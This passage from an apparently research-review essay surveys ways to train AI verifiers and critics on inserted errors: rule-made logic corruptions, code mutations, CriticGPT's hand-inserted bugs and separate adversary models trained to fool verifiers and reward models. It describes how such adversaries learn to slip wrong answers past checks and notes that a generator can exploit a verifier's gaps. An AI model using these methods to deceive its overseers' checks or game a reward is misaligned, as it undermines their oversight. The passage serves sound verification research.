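Their example of a missing fact concerns a baker called Monkey Buns. The chain concludes that baking brings him joy before establishing that he makes animal-shaped pastries, which the inference requires. Every later step and the final conclusion match the correct chain. A program that checked only final answers would label this chain correct, as it would many of the flawed solutions to Zheng and colleagues' harder problems. A method that produces such solutions in bulk and labels them as flawed is therefore valuable. It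 requires no human labels and gives the exact position of the first error.

Finally, Chi and Wang turn both chains into ordinary language, using the same background story and names, so that the two differ mainly in their reasoning. This should reduce surface cues, but unlike Kirchner and colleagues, they did not train a discriminator to look for any that remained.

### How well the trained verifiers did

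Chi and Wang trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, as verifiers with a pairwise loss. They labelled the first wrong step and every step after it as wrong. The later steps may be good inferences from the corrupted state, but they no longer follow from the original problem. At test time, the verifier scored each step of eight candidate solutions and chose the candidate with the highest minimum step score.

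Compared with using the original model as the selector, the average score across seven logic benchmarks rose from 52.8% to 59.1% with Llama and from 56.7% to 61.5% with Qwen. The best competing verifiers, which were trained on other data, averaged 57.5% and 61.0%, so the gain over them was only 1.6 points with Llama and 0.5 points with Qwen. A perfect selector would have reached 80% on Qwen's candidates.

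With Llama, it is unclear whether the verifier beats majority voting, which picks the most common of the eight answers. Chi and Wang report an average of 57.4% for voting, but the seven scores they list average 60.9%, which is higher than the verifier's score. On one benchmark, voting also beats the perfect selector, which is impossible, so at least one number must be wrong. The Qwen figures don't have these problems, and they show the verifier beating voting by 61.5% to 54.0%.

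The Llama verifier's average F1 score on ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues' collection of natural errors in maths, rose from 4.1 before training to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and 19.2 with 20,000. Training on logic errors evidently helped it find maths errors, but not by much. On the same four sets of problems, Math-Shepherd, trained with labels estimated from final answers, averages 31.5, and the verifier trained with human step labels averages 56.5. Those two verifiers started from different models and trained on maths, so the comparison understates what rule-made errors in maths might achieve.

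The corrupted chains are not trivial to check. On 100 of them, each with seven to ten steps, Gemini 3.1 found the first error 82.5% of the time, GPT-5 57.5% and GPT-4o only 16%. Some of the difficulty may come from how Chi and Wang define an error, though. They count a repeated valid step as an error, but a reader might reasonably let it pass.

### Mutated programs

Programmers have long corrupted code by rule, usually to check whether a test suite catches the bugs. A mutation changes one small part of a program, for example by replacing < with ≤ or one variable with another. Running the mutated program recomputes everything after the change, and a failed test indicates that the mutation broke something.

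The best evidence on detectors trained on such bugs comes from He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022). *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* covers three kinds of bug in Python functions: the wrong variable, the wrong operator, and arguments in the wrong order. A classifier trained on inserted wrong-variable bugs was nearly perfect on a test set made the same way. When He and colleagues replaced the inserted bugs in the test with real ones from GitHub, its recall, the share of bugs it found, fell by 56%. When they also added a realistic amount of correct code, its precision, the share of its warnings that were right, fell to 3%.

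Recall fell because real bugs don't look like inserted ones, and precision fell because correct code is much more common than buggy code. In the main experiments, the final test set for wrong-variable bugs has 336 buggy functions and 61,539 correct ones. The detector trained only on inserted bugs found 119 of the 336 and raised about 3,350 false alarms. Those false alarms were only about 5% of the correct functions, so on a test with equal numbers of buggy and correct functions, its precision would have been about 87%.

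To address this, they trained the detector in two phases, first on about 150,000 functions and a corrupted copy of each, then on several hundred real bugs mixed with many more correct functions. For wrong-variable bugs, the second phase used 626 real bugs and 118,888 correct functions.

| Training data | Wrong variable: precision | Recall | Wrong operator: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
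| Inserted bugs only | 3.4% | 35.4% | 9.7% | 49.1% |
| Real bugs only | 0% | 0% | 47.7% | 25.9% |
| Both kinds mixed in one phase | 5.7% | 24.1% | 13.0% | 41.5% |
| Inserted bugs, then inserted bugs among mostly correct code | 35.6% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 5.9% |
| Inserted bugs, then real bugs among mostly correct code | 64.8% | 13.7% | 52.3% | 44.0% |

The fourth row shows that a realistic proportion of correct code made the detector more precise even after training on no real bugs, but it found few real bugs. Replacing the inserted bugs in the second phase with real ones improved both precision and the share of real bugs found. Mixing all the training data together failed because the inserted bugs vastly outnumbered the real ones. The inserted bugs were still useful, since a detector trained only on real wrong-variable bugs never flagged anything.

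The final wrong-variable detector gave 71 warnings, 46 of which were correct. That precision is usable, but the detector missed 290 of the 336 bugs. In a separate run on the latest versions of over a thousand open-source projects, half of the 100 warnings inspected were real bugs, and another ten pointed to poor-quality code.

These detectors were small by current standards, and modern language models have far more knowledge of code. But the same arithmetic applies to any verifier trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and then used to check a model that is nearly always right.

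### Evidence on code since 2022

More recent work suggests that large language models also find mutations easier to catch than real bugs. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), 12 models reviewed circuit designs in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Each of 42 designs had a correct version, a version with one operator changed (the mutation), and a faulty version that a language model wrote while trying to get it right (the real bug). The reviewers saw one version at a time. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 mutations, and 10 of the 12 models showed the same pattern. Mahmud's explanation, which seems plausible, is that a mutation changes one visible symbol, while a language model's bug sits in code written to look right. The study did not train anything, so it doesn't show what a verifier would learn from either kind of error.

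Mahmud also found a flaw in the usual validity check. Six of the 120 supposedly faulty designs in the original collection had no bug. Their code was equivalent to the correct version and failed its tests only because of simulator quirks. These six accounted for half of the bugs that the reviewers had supposedly missed. Such examples in training data would teach a verifier to reject correct work, which the reviewers already did too often. On the cleaned benchmark, they rejected correct designs 325 times and missed bugs 59 times.

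Choosing inserted bugs that resemble real ones may help. *RXSynth* (2026), a study of bugs in Java programs, reports that Alrashedy and colleagues found that a smaller set chosen to resemble real bugs could outperform a larger unfiltered one. In another setting, training on the full synthetic set made the detector worse. So adding more rule-made errors doesn't always help, even though they cost almost nothing.

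In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people with Python experience tried to tell synthetic bugs from real ones and were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. This is encouraging, but bugs that look realistic to people may still not train a detector to find real ones, so anyone in He and colleagues' position would need to check that.

### Imitating a model's own mistakes

If unrealistic errors were the only cause of the gap, the obvious solution would be to study the mistakes a model makes and write rules that reproduce them. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 sudoku.

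They first trained models on correct solutions and looked at the multiplication errors the models still made. Many came from carrying a digit incorrectly, so half of the errors they inserted in addition steps were carrying errors. The rest changed one or two digits or shifted the result by a small amount. To test the rules, they took 100 solutions with a natural error from each model, stopped just before the error, and had the program generate 10,000 wrong versions of the next step. Between 95% and 99% of the models' errors exactly matched one of the generated versions.

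They then trained new copies of the models on solutions, 80% of which were entirely correct. The rest contained one to four inserted errors, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They excluded the wrong steps from the loss so that the models learned to react to errors rather than make them.

Accuracy improved by less than five points on multiplication. On sudoku it improved by about ten points for two models and not at all for the third. Wu and colleagues then cut solutions off just after their first error and had the models continue. The gains were small because the models handled natural errors worse than inserted ones. On sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, the Gemma model recognised 83% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones. Qwen still recognised 78% of natural errors on multiplication,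 but it corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the inserted ones. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the original error.

Wu and colleagues think nearly complete coverage was not enough because their program's errors lacked the context in which natural errors occur. The program put errors at random places, so most probably fell on steps the model could do correctly, where it could notice that the number differed from its own result. A natural error falls on a step the model gets wrong, so its own result may agree with the mistake. The repeated errors fit this explanation. But more elaborate ways of choosing where to put the errors didn't help, so the problem may be difficult to fix by rule.

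This was a test of self-correction, which differs from a verifier's job. The developer asks a verifier to judge every step, so it doesn't have to interrupt a solution it is writing. It also doesn't have to produce the right step. It can be larger than the model it checks, or come from a different family, which makes it less likely to share that model's blind spots.

Even so, the recognition results are relevant to verifiers. The natural errors came from copies trained only on correct solutions, so the model that judged them was not quite the model that made them, but the two shared their starting weights. Developers often train a verifier from the same starting model as the generator, and they should expect some of the same trouble. Coverage of the generator's errors is weak evidence that the verifier will catch them, and high accuracy on inserted errors is even weaker evidence. The only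 reliable check is to test the verifier on natural errors. Wu and colleagues used very small models and two narrow tasks, so the fall from 94% to 8% may not be typical.

### A method that works on both kinds of error

Kim and colleagues' results are more encouraging, although their method never trains on the inserted errors as labelled examples. They want to label each step of a solution as true or false when they know only the correct final answer. If v is a list of labels for the steps z of a solution to problem x, and y* is the correct answer, they score the list by

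R(v) = P(v, y* | x, z)

R is the probability that a language model assigns to a set of labels followed by the correct answer. The hypothesis is that accurate labels make the correct answer more probable. A search starts from a good guess at the labels and flips one at a time. It keeps a flip that raises R, and keeps one that lowers R only with some probability, which shrinks during the search.

The test data consists of reasoning about logic puzzles and everyday questions. Some of it had random steps negated, and Qwen3-4B, a small model, wrote the rest. The table gives the share of steps labelled correctly, with Qwen3-4B labelling the reasoning that had negated steps. The direct method gives a model the answer and asks it to label the steps.

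| Problems | Method | Corrupted by rule | Qwen3-4B's own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Direct | 59% | 74% |
| Logic puzzles | Search | 91% | 92% |
| Everyday questions | Direct | 52% | 59% |
| Everyday questions | Search | 94% | 86% |

The search keeps most of its advantage on natural errors, but GPT-4.1 labelled these, so some labels may be wrong. The proportion of wrong steps probably also differs between the two columns, which makes small differences hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues call the natural-error results preliminary and warn that performance can depend on how the errors are distributed. With the same model, the search labelled only 71% of steps correctly on school maths, which they think was partly due to how they corrupted the numbers. They did not test natural errors on school maths.

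The practical benefit shrank more than the labelling accuracy did. Training Qwen3-4B on labels from the search and using it to fix corrupted logic chains improved its final answers by 10 to 12 points. On chains the model had written itself, the same method raised accuracy only from 71.2% to 73.0%. The corrupted chains had more to fix, because half of their steps were wrong.

The search didn't train on inserted bad steps, so it cannot overfit to them, and this result doesn't contradict those of He and Wu. It suggests that rule-made errors can avoid the gap if they are used as a low-effort first test of a method that learns from something else.

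### Slips and misunderstandings

A program following fixed rules can easily introduce an error in one step, such as a wrong digit or a changed operator. Whether it can introduce conceptual errors depends on whether the concept is written down as a rule. In Chi and Wang's logic problems the concepts are written as rules, so a program can apply "if A then B" backwards, which is a common misunderstanding. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) similarly separates calculation errors, such as a flipped sign, from reasoning errors, such as a misapplied rule or an unjustified inference. It inserts one error at the start of a maths solution and rewards the model for still reaching the right answer, so it trains the model to recover from errors rather than training a verifier.

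The exam problem shows the limits of making errors by rule. A program could replace "twice as long" with "one and a half times as long" if someone had thought to write that rule. The solution in which John takes two 15-minute breaks is harder to produce by rule, because it adds a new premise that is false but sounds reasonable, and a fixed rule cannot judge what would sound reasonable in a problem about exams. Problems about paint or lemonade would need different false premises.

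Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates limit the variety of errors and that their approach works best on problems with an explicit logical form. For Dafny, a programming language in which programs come with formal specifications, *Improving Debugging in Verification-Aware Languages Through Automated Fault Localization* (2026) similarly warns that its predefined mutations may not represent complex logic errors or subtle mistakes in the specification. Several of those mutations came from bug fixes in real Dafny projects, which makes them more realistic, but they cover only mistakes that someone has already fixed.

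A rule could probably produce some conceptual errors in proofs. In Pandit and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a result for one input and then claimed it held in general, which resembles a proof by cases with the other cases missing. A program could delete all but one case from a Lean proof, confirm that the remainder no longer proves the theorem, and have a language model translate it into mathematical prose. The model might repair the gap or add a new error, so the translation would need checking too.

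Another option is to have a language model write the error while a program does everything else. *BugGen 2.0* (Luu, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) does this for hardware designs. Ordinary algorithms choose where to put each bug and validate it, and the model only rewrites a small piece of code. The system produced as many bugs as requested, and each one compiled and made at least two tests fail. To save computing time, it also generated alternative bugs in the same places and simulated only some of them, which avoided 64% of these simulations on one design. The unsimulated bugs have estimated labels, so a training set that includes them loses some of the certainty that is the main attraction of making errors by rule.

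This division of work lets the model propose errors that no one wrote a rule for, without changing the model's weights. It still requires a program that can tell whether the result is wrong. Tests can do this for code and provers can do it for formal logic, but neither works for an argument in ordinary prose.

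## What do errors inserted by people add?

Inserting errors by hand is slow, but a person, unlike a fixed rule, can invent a false premise that sounds reasonable in a particular problem and can tell whether a change has made an argument in ordinary prose wrong. The best-known use of the method is CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained in 2024 to review code written by ChatGPT. Training on hand-inserted bugs made it better at finding such bugs and, to a lesser extent, bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own. It also learned to overlook types of error that people seldom insert.

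### Misleading summaries

CriticGPT grew out of an earlier OpenAI experiment. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write critiques of short summaries. One summary wrongly described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique corrected it to a video game.

They wanted to know whether such critiques help people find flaws. A reader who sees eight model-written critiques may accept some that are wrong, so counting the flaws people reported would not answer this. They therefore asked some people to write summaries with a flaw that was hard to detect, and to record the flaw. Other people who reviewed the summaries found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them, with a margin of about five points on each figure.

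The person who inserts an error knows about it, so a developer can count it as missed even if no reviewer finds it, whereas a natural error would go unnoticed. In this experiment, reviewers missed more than half of the intended flaws even with help. Saunders and colleagues used these summaries to test people and models, not for training.

### How CriticGPT's contractors inserted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, brought inserted errors into training. They took questions and answers mostly from the data that OpenAI collects to train ChatGPT, and kept answers that were at least half Python code. A contractor then worked through four steps, which they call tampering:

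1. Edit the code to insert one or more subtle bugs.
2. Describe each bug as if the contractor had found it while reviewing someone else's code.
3. Run a critic on the new code three times and check that it misses each bug at least once.
4. Rank four critiques of the code. Three come from models, and the fourth, the "gold critique", consists of the contractor's own description.

Suppose a function should open a file only if it is inside a folder called /safedir. Checking whether the file's path starts with "/safedir" looks right, but it would also let users open files in /safedir2. ChatGPT made this mistake unprompted in one of the paper's examples. A contractor could insert the same bug by replacing a correct check with this one, and would then write a sentence or two explaining the danger.

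In step 3, the contractors act as an adversary that responds to the model, as a sneaky prover does. McAleese and colleagues updated the contractors' critic twice during the months of data collection, so many bugs were aimed at ChatGPT and many others at an early version of CriticGPT.

However, the check is lenient. If a critic catches a bug with probability p on each attempt, it misses the bug at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − p³. A stricter rule could require it to miss all three times, which has probability (1 − p)³.

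| How often the critic catches the bug | Passes if it misses at least once | Passes if it misses all three times |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 3% | 0.0001% |

So the check mainly removes bugs that the critic nearly always finds. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce even this rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both them and the critics to find. A stricter rule would produce harder bugs but would take contractors many more attempts.

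### Why a known bug helps

CriticGPT's training otherwise resembled ChatGPT's. A reward model learned to predict how contractors ranked critiques, and reinforcement learning then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The critic therefore depends on the contractors' rankings, and critiques are difficult to judge. Trębacz, who worked on both CriticGPT and OpenAI's later code reviewer, says that even very experienced engineers struggle to judge comments on code they don't maintain. More than once, she has thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour of investigating that the model was right.

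A written description of the bug gives contractors a much easier question, which is whether the critique mentions it. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed more often on this question than on others, such as whether a critique contained nitpicks. When two contractors compared the overall quality of critiques, they often disagreed if the code was ordinary low-rated code, but agreed significantly more often if it had an inserted bug and a description. The inserted bugs also tended to be more severe, which may explain some of the improvement, since a critique that misses a severe bug is easier to mark down.

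To test whether tampering was necessary, McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on rankings for unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that the noisier rankings produced a worse reward model.

This is the most direct evidence that inserted errors help, but it has two weaknesses. GPT-4 did the evaluation in place of people, because the critics performed too poorly to justify a human study. Removing the tampered code may also have left much less training data. The paper's token counts imply about 7,300 examples with a human-written critique and 5,700 without one, and McAleese and colleagues don't report replacing the removed examples.

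### From a written critique to a score

A verifier only has to give a wrong solution a low score, while a critic has to write out what is wrong. For the tampered solution to the problem about John's exams, which gives the third exam as 67.5 minutes, a critic should write that "twice as long" does not mean one and a half times as long.

Better agreement on rankings seems to have mattered most for CriticGPT, but it doesn't help an ordinary verifier, because nobody has to rank its output. Tampering still provides labelled data for the verifier, because the contractor knows the edited answer is wrong. The original and edited answers also share most of their style and layout, which suits a pairwise loss. The original might contain a bug of its own, so a developer would have to check it before labelling it correct. Even without that check, the pair teaches the verifier to prefer the less flawed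 answer.

The contractor's description of the inserted error would be more useful for a verifier that writes an analysis before giving a score, as DeepSeekMath-V2's does. A developer could compare the analysis with the description. This comparison would not show whether any other problems the analysis reported were real, so it could do only part of what Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier does.

McAleese and colleagues trained a kind of verifier, which they call a discriminator, on pairs of good and bad code to predict the probability that a piece of code was good. They mainly wanted to measure how well the models could detect flaws that the critics failed to mention. They also used the discriminators to test for surface cues, such as a contractor's different way of naming variables, as Kirchner and colleagues did with theirs.

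Small discriminators struggled to tell tampered code from the rest, and performance improved smoothly with size. This is good evidence that the edits left no simple trace, but it also suggests that a small verifier would have trouble learning from these bugs. A verifier as small as those that worked best in Kirchner and colleagues' game might need to train on easier inserted errors first.

The discriminators' scores were also a poor guide to how well critics did. McAleese and colleagues found that critics still caught the inserted bug in about 54% of the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong. This suggests that a model asked to write out the problems can find errors that it misses when it only gives a score. However, a critic's task is easier in one respect, because it can list several possible problems and succeed if one of them is the bug, while a discriminator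 must also recognise good code.

Saunders and colleagues had worried about the opposite case, in which a model can tell that an answer is flawed but can't explain why. They found no clear sign that larger models closed this gap. Together, the two studies suggest that a score and a written critique capture partly different knowledge, so a developer may want to train a verifier to produce both.

### Results on inserted and natural bugs

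McAleese and colleagues compared critiques by ChatGPT and CriticGPT with those of human contractors. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On code with inserted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time, and both models caught many more of the bugs than the contractors did. A rough extrapolation suggests that ChatGPT would need about 30 times more pretraining compute to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT.

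The natural bugs came from answers that a contractor had already given a low score, with a clear explanation of what was wrong. Gains on these bugs were smaller.

| Comparison on natural bugs | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT vs. contractor alone | 62.8% |
| Contractor helped by CriticGPT vs. contractor alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT vs. ChatGPT | 62.7% |

These figures measure which critiques raters preferred, not how many bugs the critiques identified. Contractors working alone made the fewest trivial or false complaints, followed by contractors helped by CriticGPT, then CriticGPT alone, then ChatGPT.

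In a further experiment, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with its critique. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of this difference may come from how CriticGPT influenced the reviewers or from which answers it flagged. Still, it suggests that what CriticGPT learned from bugs inserted into Python code also helped it find errors in other tasks.

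### What CriticGPT learned to overlook

The inserted bugs were more severe than the natural ones and harder for people to spot. This is partly because McAleese and colleagues used only natural bugs that a contractor had already found. The comparison therefore leaves out natural bugs that nobody noticed, which are the ones a verifier most needs to catch.

Inserted and natural bugs also differed in type, which affected what CriticGPT learned. Reinforcement learning improved its results more on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and it learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On natural bugs, CriticGPT could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers attribute this to CriticGPT's greater caution and to the smaller amount of compute used to train it. It found more natural bugs and raised fewer false alarms than a version of ChatGPT trained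 on the usual data with a similar amount of compute.

A search at test time partly made up for the lost thoroughness. The search forces the critic to comment on more parts of the code, then uses the reward model to choose among 28 candidate critiques. Longer critiques caught more bugs but contained more false complaints.

Such gaps are a serious problem for a verifier that supplies rewards, because the generator can learn to exploit them. A contractor may never think to insert the error, but an adversary trained against the verifier would find the gap.

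A test on competitive programming was also discouraging. McAleese and colleagues sampled ChatGPT many times on hard problems to get pairs of solutions, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed, without running the code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic gave them no significant help. The researchers suspect the comparison was unfair to the critic, because each pair took many samples to find and the critic got only one attempt at each solution. But these were natural errors, selected for being hard to spot, and a critic trained mostly on inserted bugs did not catch enough of them to help.

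The code in the other tests was short and in a single file, so the results are weak evidence about bugs spread across a large program. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert bugs, instead of paying people to do it, so that the bugs are closer to a model's real mistakes.

### Questions written to fool a model

Researchers in language processing have studied a similar method, adversarial data collection, for longer. People write examples that a particular model gets wrong, and these become training data. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran the best-controlled test of the method in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They showed crowdworkers short Wikipedia passages and asked for five questions about each. They randomly assigned each worker to try to fool the model BERT, try to fool the model ELECTRA, or write questions with no model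 involved. Workers in the first two groups earned a 15-cent bonus for each question the model got wrong.

The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each source. Training on adversarial questions usually improved scores on other adversarial questions. For example, a RoBERTa model trained on questions that had fooled BERT scored 6 to 9 points higher on three earlier adversarial test sets than one trained on ordinary questions.

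Training BERT on questions that had fooled it usually hurt its performance on datasets from other sources. On nine of 12 such datasets, it did significantly better after training on ordinary questions instead, and on six of those nine the difference was more than 10 points. On biomedical research questions, it gave exactly the right answer 35.1% of the time after ordinary training and 23.5% after training on the questions that had fooled it. Adding the original training data to both training sets narrowed the gap but didn't reliably remove it.

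The likely reason is that people write different questions when they are trying to fool a model. Only 50 of the questions that had fooled BERT began with "when", compared with 148 in the ordinary set of the same size. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers avoided them. CriticGPT had a similar problem with rare types of bug. In both cases, people targeted the model's weaknesses, and the model trained on their examples did worse on what they had left out.

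Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers an existing question to edit instead of asking them to write a new one. McAleese and colleagues' contractors did essentially this by editing real answers from ChatGPT. Editing keeps most of the text natural, but CriticGPT's results suggest that the choice of bugs can still be skewed.

*Beat the AI* (2020) found more favourable results. Training on questions that had fooled an older, weaker model lowered BERT's and RoBERTa's scores on ordinary questions by only 2.1 and 2.8 points. But there were signs that the questions become less like ordinary ones as the model they must fool gets stronger. If the same is true of tampering, the errors contractors insert would become less like natural ones each time a developer improved the critic.

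In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), contractors used software tools to write passages that a text classifier would wrongly accept. Training on these passages made the classifier harder to fool without making it less reliable on ordinary text. The researchers also tried to fine-tune a language model to do the contractors' job, but failed. This result best supports using people as adversaries, although a classifier for a single narrow property has much less to learn than a verifier of mathematics or code.

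All these studies used models that are now small and old. A current model was trained on far more text, so a skewed set of a few thousand examples might do less damage to what it has already learned. But CriticGPT started from a much stronger model than BERT and still learned to overlook errors.

### Price and recent uses

Kaushik and colleagues spent about $50,000 over seven months to collect more than 150,000 questions and answers, at roughly 33 cents each. But a crowdworker needed only two or three minutes to read a short passage and write five questions.

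Inserting a subtle bug takes more skill and time. McAleese and colleagues do not give a price. As an illustration, if a contractor earning $60 an hour needs half an hour to insert, describe and check a bug, each bug costs $30. The 7,300 examples in CriticGPT's data would then cost about $220,000, and 100,000 would cost $3 million. A large AI company could afford this, but most academic groups could not. Errors in problems that require a doctorate to understand would cost considerably more each.

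Having a model write the first draft saves some work. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, used this approach to build a test of whether models can find errors. They had a version of GPT-4 write flawed solutions to very hard science questions, then asked 20 experts, 17 of them with PhDs, to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with a calculator and internet access. The experts changed 165 drafts and accepted 33 as they were.

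Even when they had a draft, the experts usually had to do some work. They also asked for changes to the questions, and in 19 cases Recchia and colleagues altered the multiple-choice options, most often because an expert could not build a good deceptive argument for any of the wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues hope that experts write different kinds of errors than a trained adversary would, but they did not test this.

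OpenAI seems to have moved towards natural errors. Describing the company's later code reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues say CriticGPT influenced their work but was built for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for deployment. They don't mention inserted bugs, and they test the reviewer on real problems that programmers had already confirmed. The reviewer consistently found a larger share of the known problems in code written by people than in code written by Codex, the OpenAI coding model that also does the reviewing. The human mistakes were accidental, so they are only loosely comparable to inserted errors, but the result suggests that practice on human errors may be a poor substitute for practice on the model's own.

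### Can people still write errors that models miss?

By 2024, models were better than experienced contractors at finding inserted bugs. But contractors may still be able to write bugs that models miss, because writing a bug is easier than finding one. The contractor knows where the bug is and can keep trying until the model misses it, while the model has to search the whole program.

No study covered here has measured how often people can do this with the strongest models of 2026, so the evidence is indirect. Recchia and colleagues tested models from late 2024 and early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, and found that human experts still outperformed the best of them on some datasets.

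*BugScope* (2025), a more recent comparison, covers 33 real bugs from 21 open-source projects. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got an F1 score of 0.51, and Cursor's BugBot got 0.43. F1 combines the share of bugs found with the share of warnings that were right, so a low score could come from false alarms as well as missed bugs. The researchers were also comparing these tools with their own, which scored 0.87. Newer models probably do better. But strong coding tools evidently still have trouble with bugs that programmers made by accident, and a person trying to hide a bug should be able to make one at least as hard to find.

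Expertise may be the harder limit. McAleese and colleagues noticed that contractors sometimes didn't know enough to review a piece of code, for instance because it used an unfamiliar Python library. The same gap would limit the bugs they can insert. Someone who doesn't understand a proof in algebraic geometry can still change a sign in it, but a current model would probably catch that. Inserting a subtle conceptual error requires understanding the proof, and fewer people will be able to do that as models take on harder problems.

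A developer could measure this directly by recording how many attempts contractors need to get a bug past each new version of the critic. If that number rose sharply while the critic improved little on natural errors, the contractors' time would be better spent labelling natural errors. McAleese and colleagues updated their critic twice, so they could have made this comparison, but they don't report one.

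## Can a separate model be the adversary instead?

A separate model can probably do the sneaky prover's job. The theory fits separate models better than one model playing both roles, because Kirchner and colleagues' proof relies on changing one prover without the other, which requires separate weights. But the evidence is indirect, since none of the experiments below compares a separate adversary with a sneaky role on the same task, and one system that appears to use a separate adversary probably doesn't.

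### How it would work

A developer could proceed like this:

1. Train a first verifier on ordinary solutions, right and wrong, from the model that users will get.
2. Copy that model, or choose another, and train the copy by reinforcement learning. It earns the verifier's score when ground truth marks its solution wrong, and a penalty when the solution is correct.
3. Add the copy's wrong solutions to the verifier's data and train the verifier again.
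4. Repeat until a newly trained copy can no longer fool the verifier, then delete the copies or lock them away.

The deployed model stays frozen during this training. Once the verifier is finished, the developer can train the deployed model only in the helpful role, so that its solutions are easy to check.

A more cautious option is to play the whole prover-verifier game with a copy of the model in both the helpful and sneaky roles, and keep only the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues' results on how hard their verifiers became to fool would still apply, because the verifier's training doesn't change. The developer loses only the helpful prover and has to train a new one without the sneaky role.

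An adversary that plays only the sneaky role is less well tested as a source of training data. Kirchner and colleagues used fresh attackers of this kind to measure robustness. Several exploited early verifiers, so a model can learn the sneaky role without also playing a helpful one. But Kirchner and colleagues never trained a verifier on what these attackers wrote.

The developer has to choose the adversary's starting weights. A copy of the deployed model has the same knowledge and tendencies, so its deliberate errors should look more like the deployed model's own. Using a copy also fits Kirchner and colleagues' definition of soundness, which covers adversaries of the same model class. A stronger model might prepare the verifier for the deployed model's successors, while a smaller one would save compute.

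Resetting the adversary to its starting weights each round keeps it close to the deployed model and lets the developer compare how many training steps the adversary needs to fool each verifier. Continuing from the last round's weights saves compute, but the adversary may come to rely on a few tricks.

The developer can also give the adversary the correct answer. For example, an adversary told that John's third exam took 45 minutes can focus entirely on making a different number look right. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' results suggest that knowingly writing falsehoods makes a model more misaligned, but the adversary never reaches users.

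### An adversary that rewrites single steps

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest example. It trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, against each other. One copy, the sneaky generator, takes a correct step from another model's solution, picks one of five common error types and rewrites the step to be wrong. The other copy is a verifier that writes a short analysis of a step and then judges it. Both began with supervised training on human-labelled steps from PRM800K.

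The generator might rewrite a step without making it wrong, so Chen and colleagues check each rewrite. The model that wrote the solution completes it several times from the original step and several times from the rewritten one. They keep the pair only if at least 75% of the completions from the original step reach the right answer and none from the rewritten step do. This check needs only the final answer, but it discards errors that the model sometimes recovers from.

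The generator earns +1 if its step passes the check and the verifier accepts it, and −1 otherwise. The verifier earns +1 for a correct judgment and −1 for a wrong one.

The table gives the average of the verifier's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong steps, so guessing would score 50. DeltaBench contains long reasoning by models such as DeepSeek-R1.

| Test set | Before the game | After round 1 | After round 2 |
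|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 70.8 | 76.8 | 77.7 |
| PRM800K | 71.0 | 72.8 | 75.8 |
| DeltaBench | 54.9 | 58.8 | 60.5 |

The steps in these test sets came from models that were trying to answer correctly. So training on deliberate errors did help with natural ones, unlike much of the training on errors generated by rules.

However, the generator that supplied the round 1 errors had only imitated examples and never trained against the verifier. Adversarial training can account only for the round 2 gain, which was 0.9 points on ProcessBench, 3.0 on PRM800K and 1.7 on DeltaBench. Round 2 also gave the verifier more data, which may explain part of that gain. A frozen generator with the same check might have achieved most of the overall improvement.

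Training on attacks against the newest verifier lowered accuracy. The round 1 generator's attacks on the round 1 verifier succeeded only 13.2% of the time, and training on the results cut ProcessBench accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues instead trained the final verifier on that generator's attacks on the original verifier, which succeeded 32.5% of the time. They suspect that an unbalanced game leads to overfitting. Kirchner and colleagues avoided this imbalance by training the prover until its wrong solutions scored as well as correct ones, which takes more compute but is probably the better rule.

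### An adversary without an answer key

Ground truth is harder to find for essays or advice. Developers score these with a reward model, a verifier-like model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate adversary against such models and replaced ground truth with disagreement between two of them. The adversary's reward is:

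R = R₁ − λ · R₂ if R₁ is above T

R = R₁ − C otherwise

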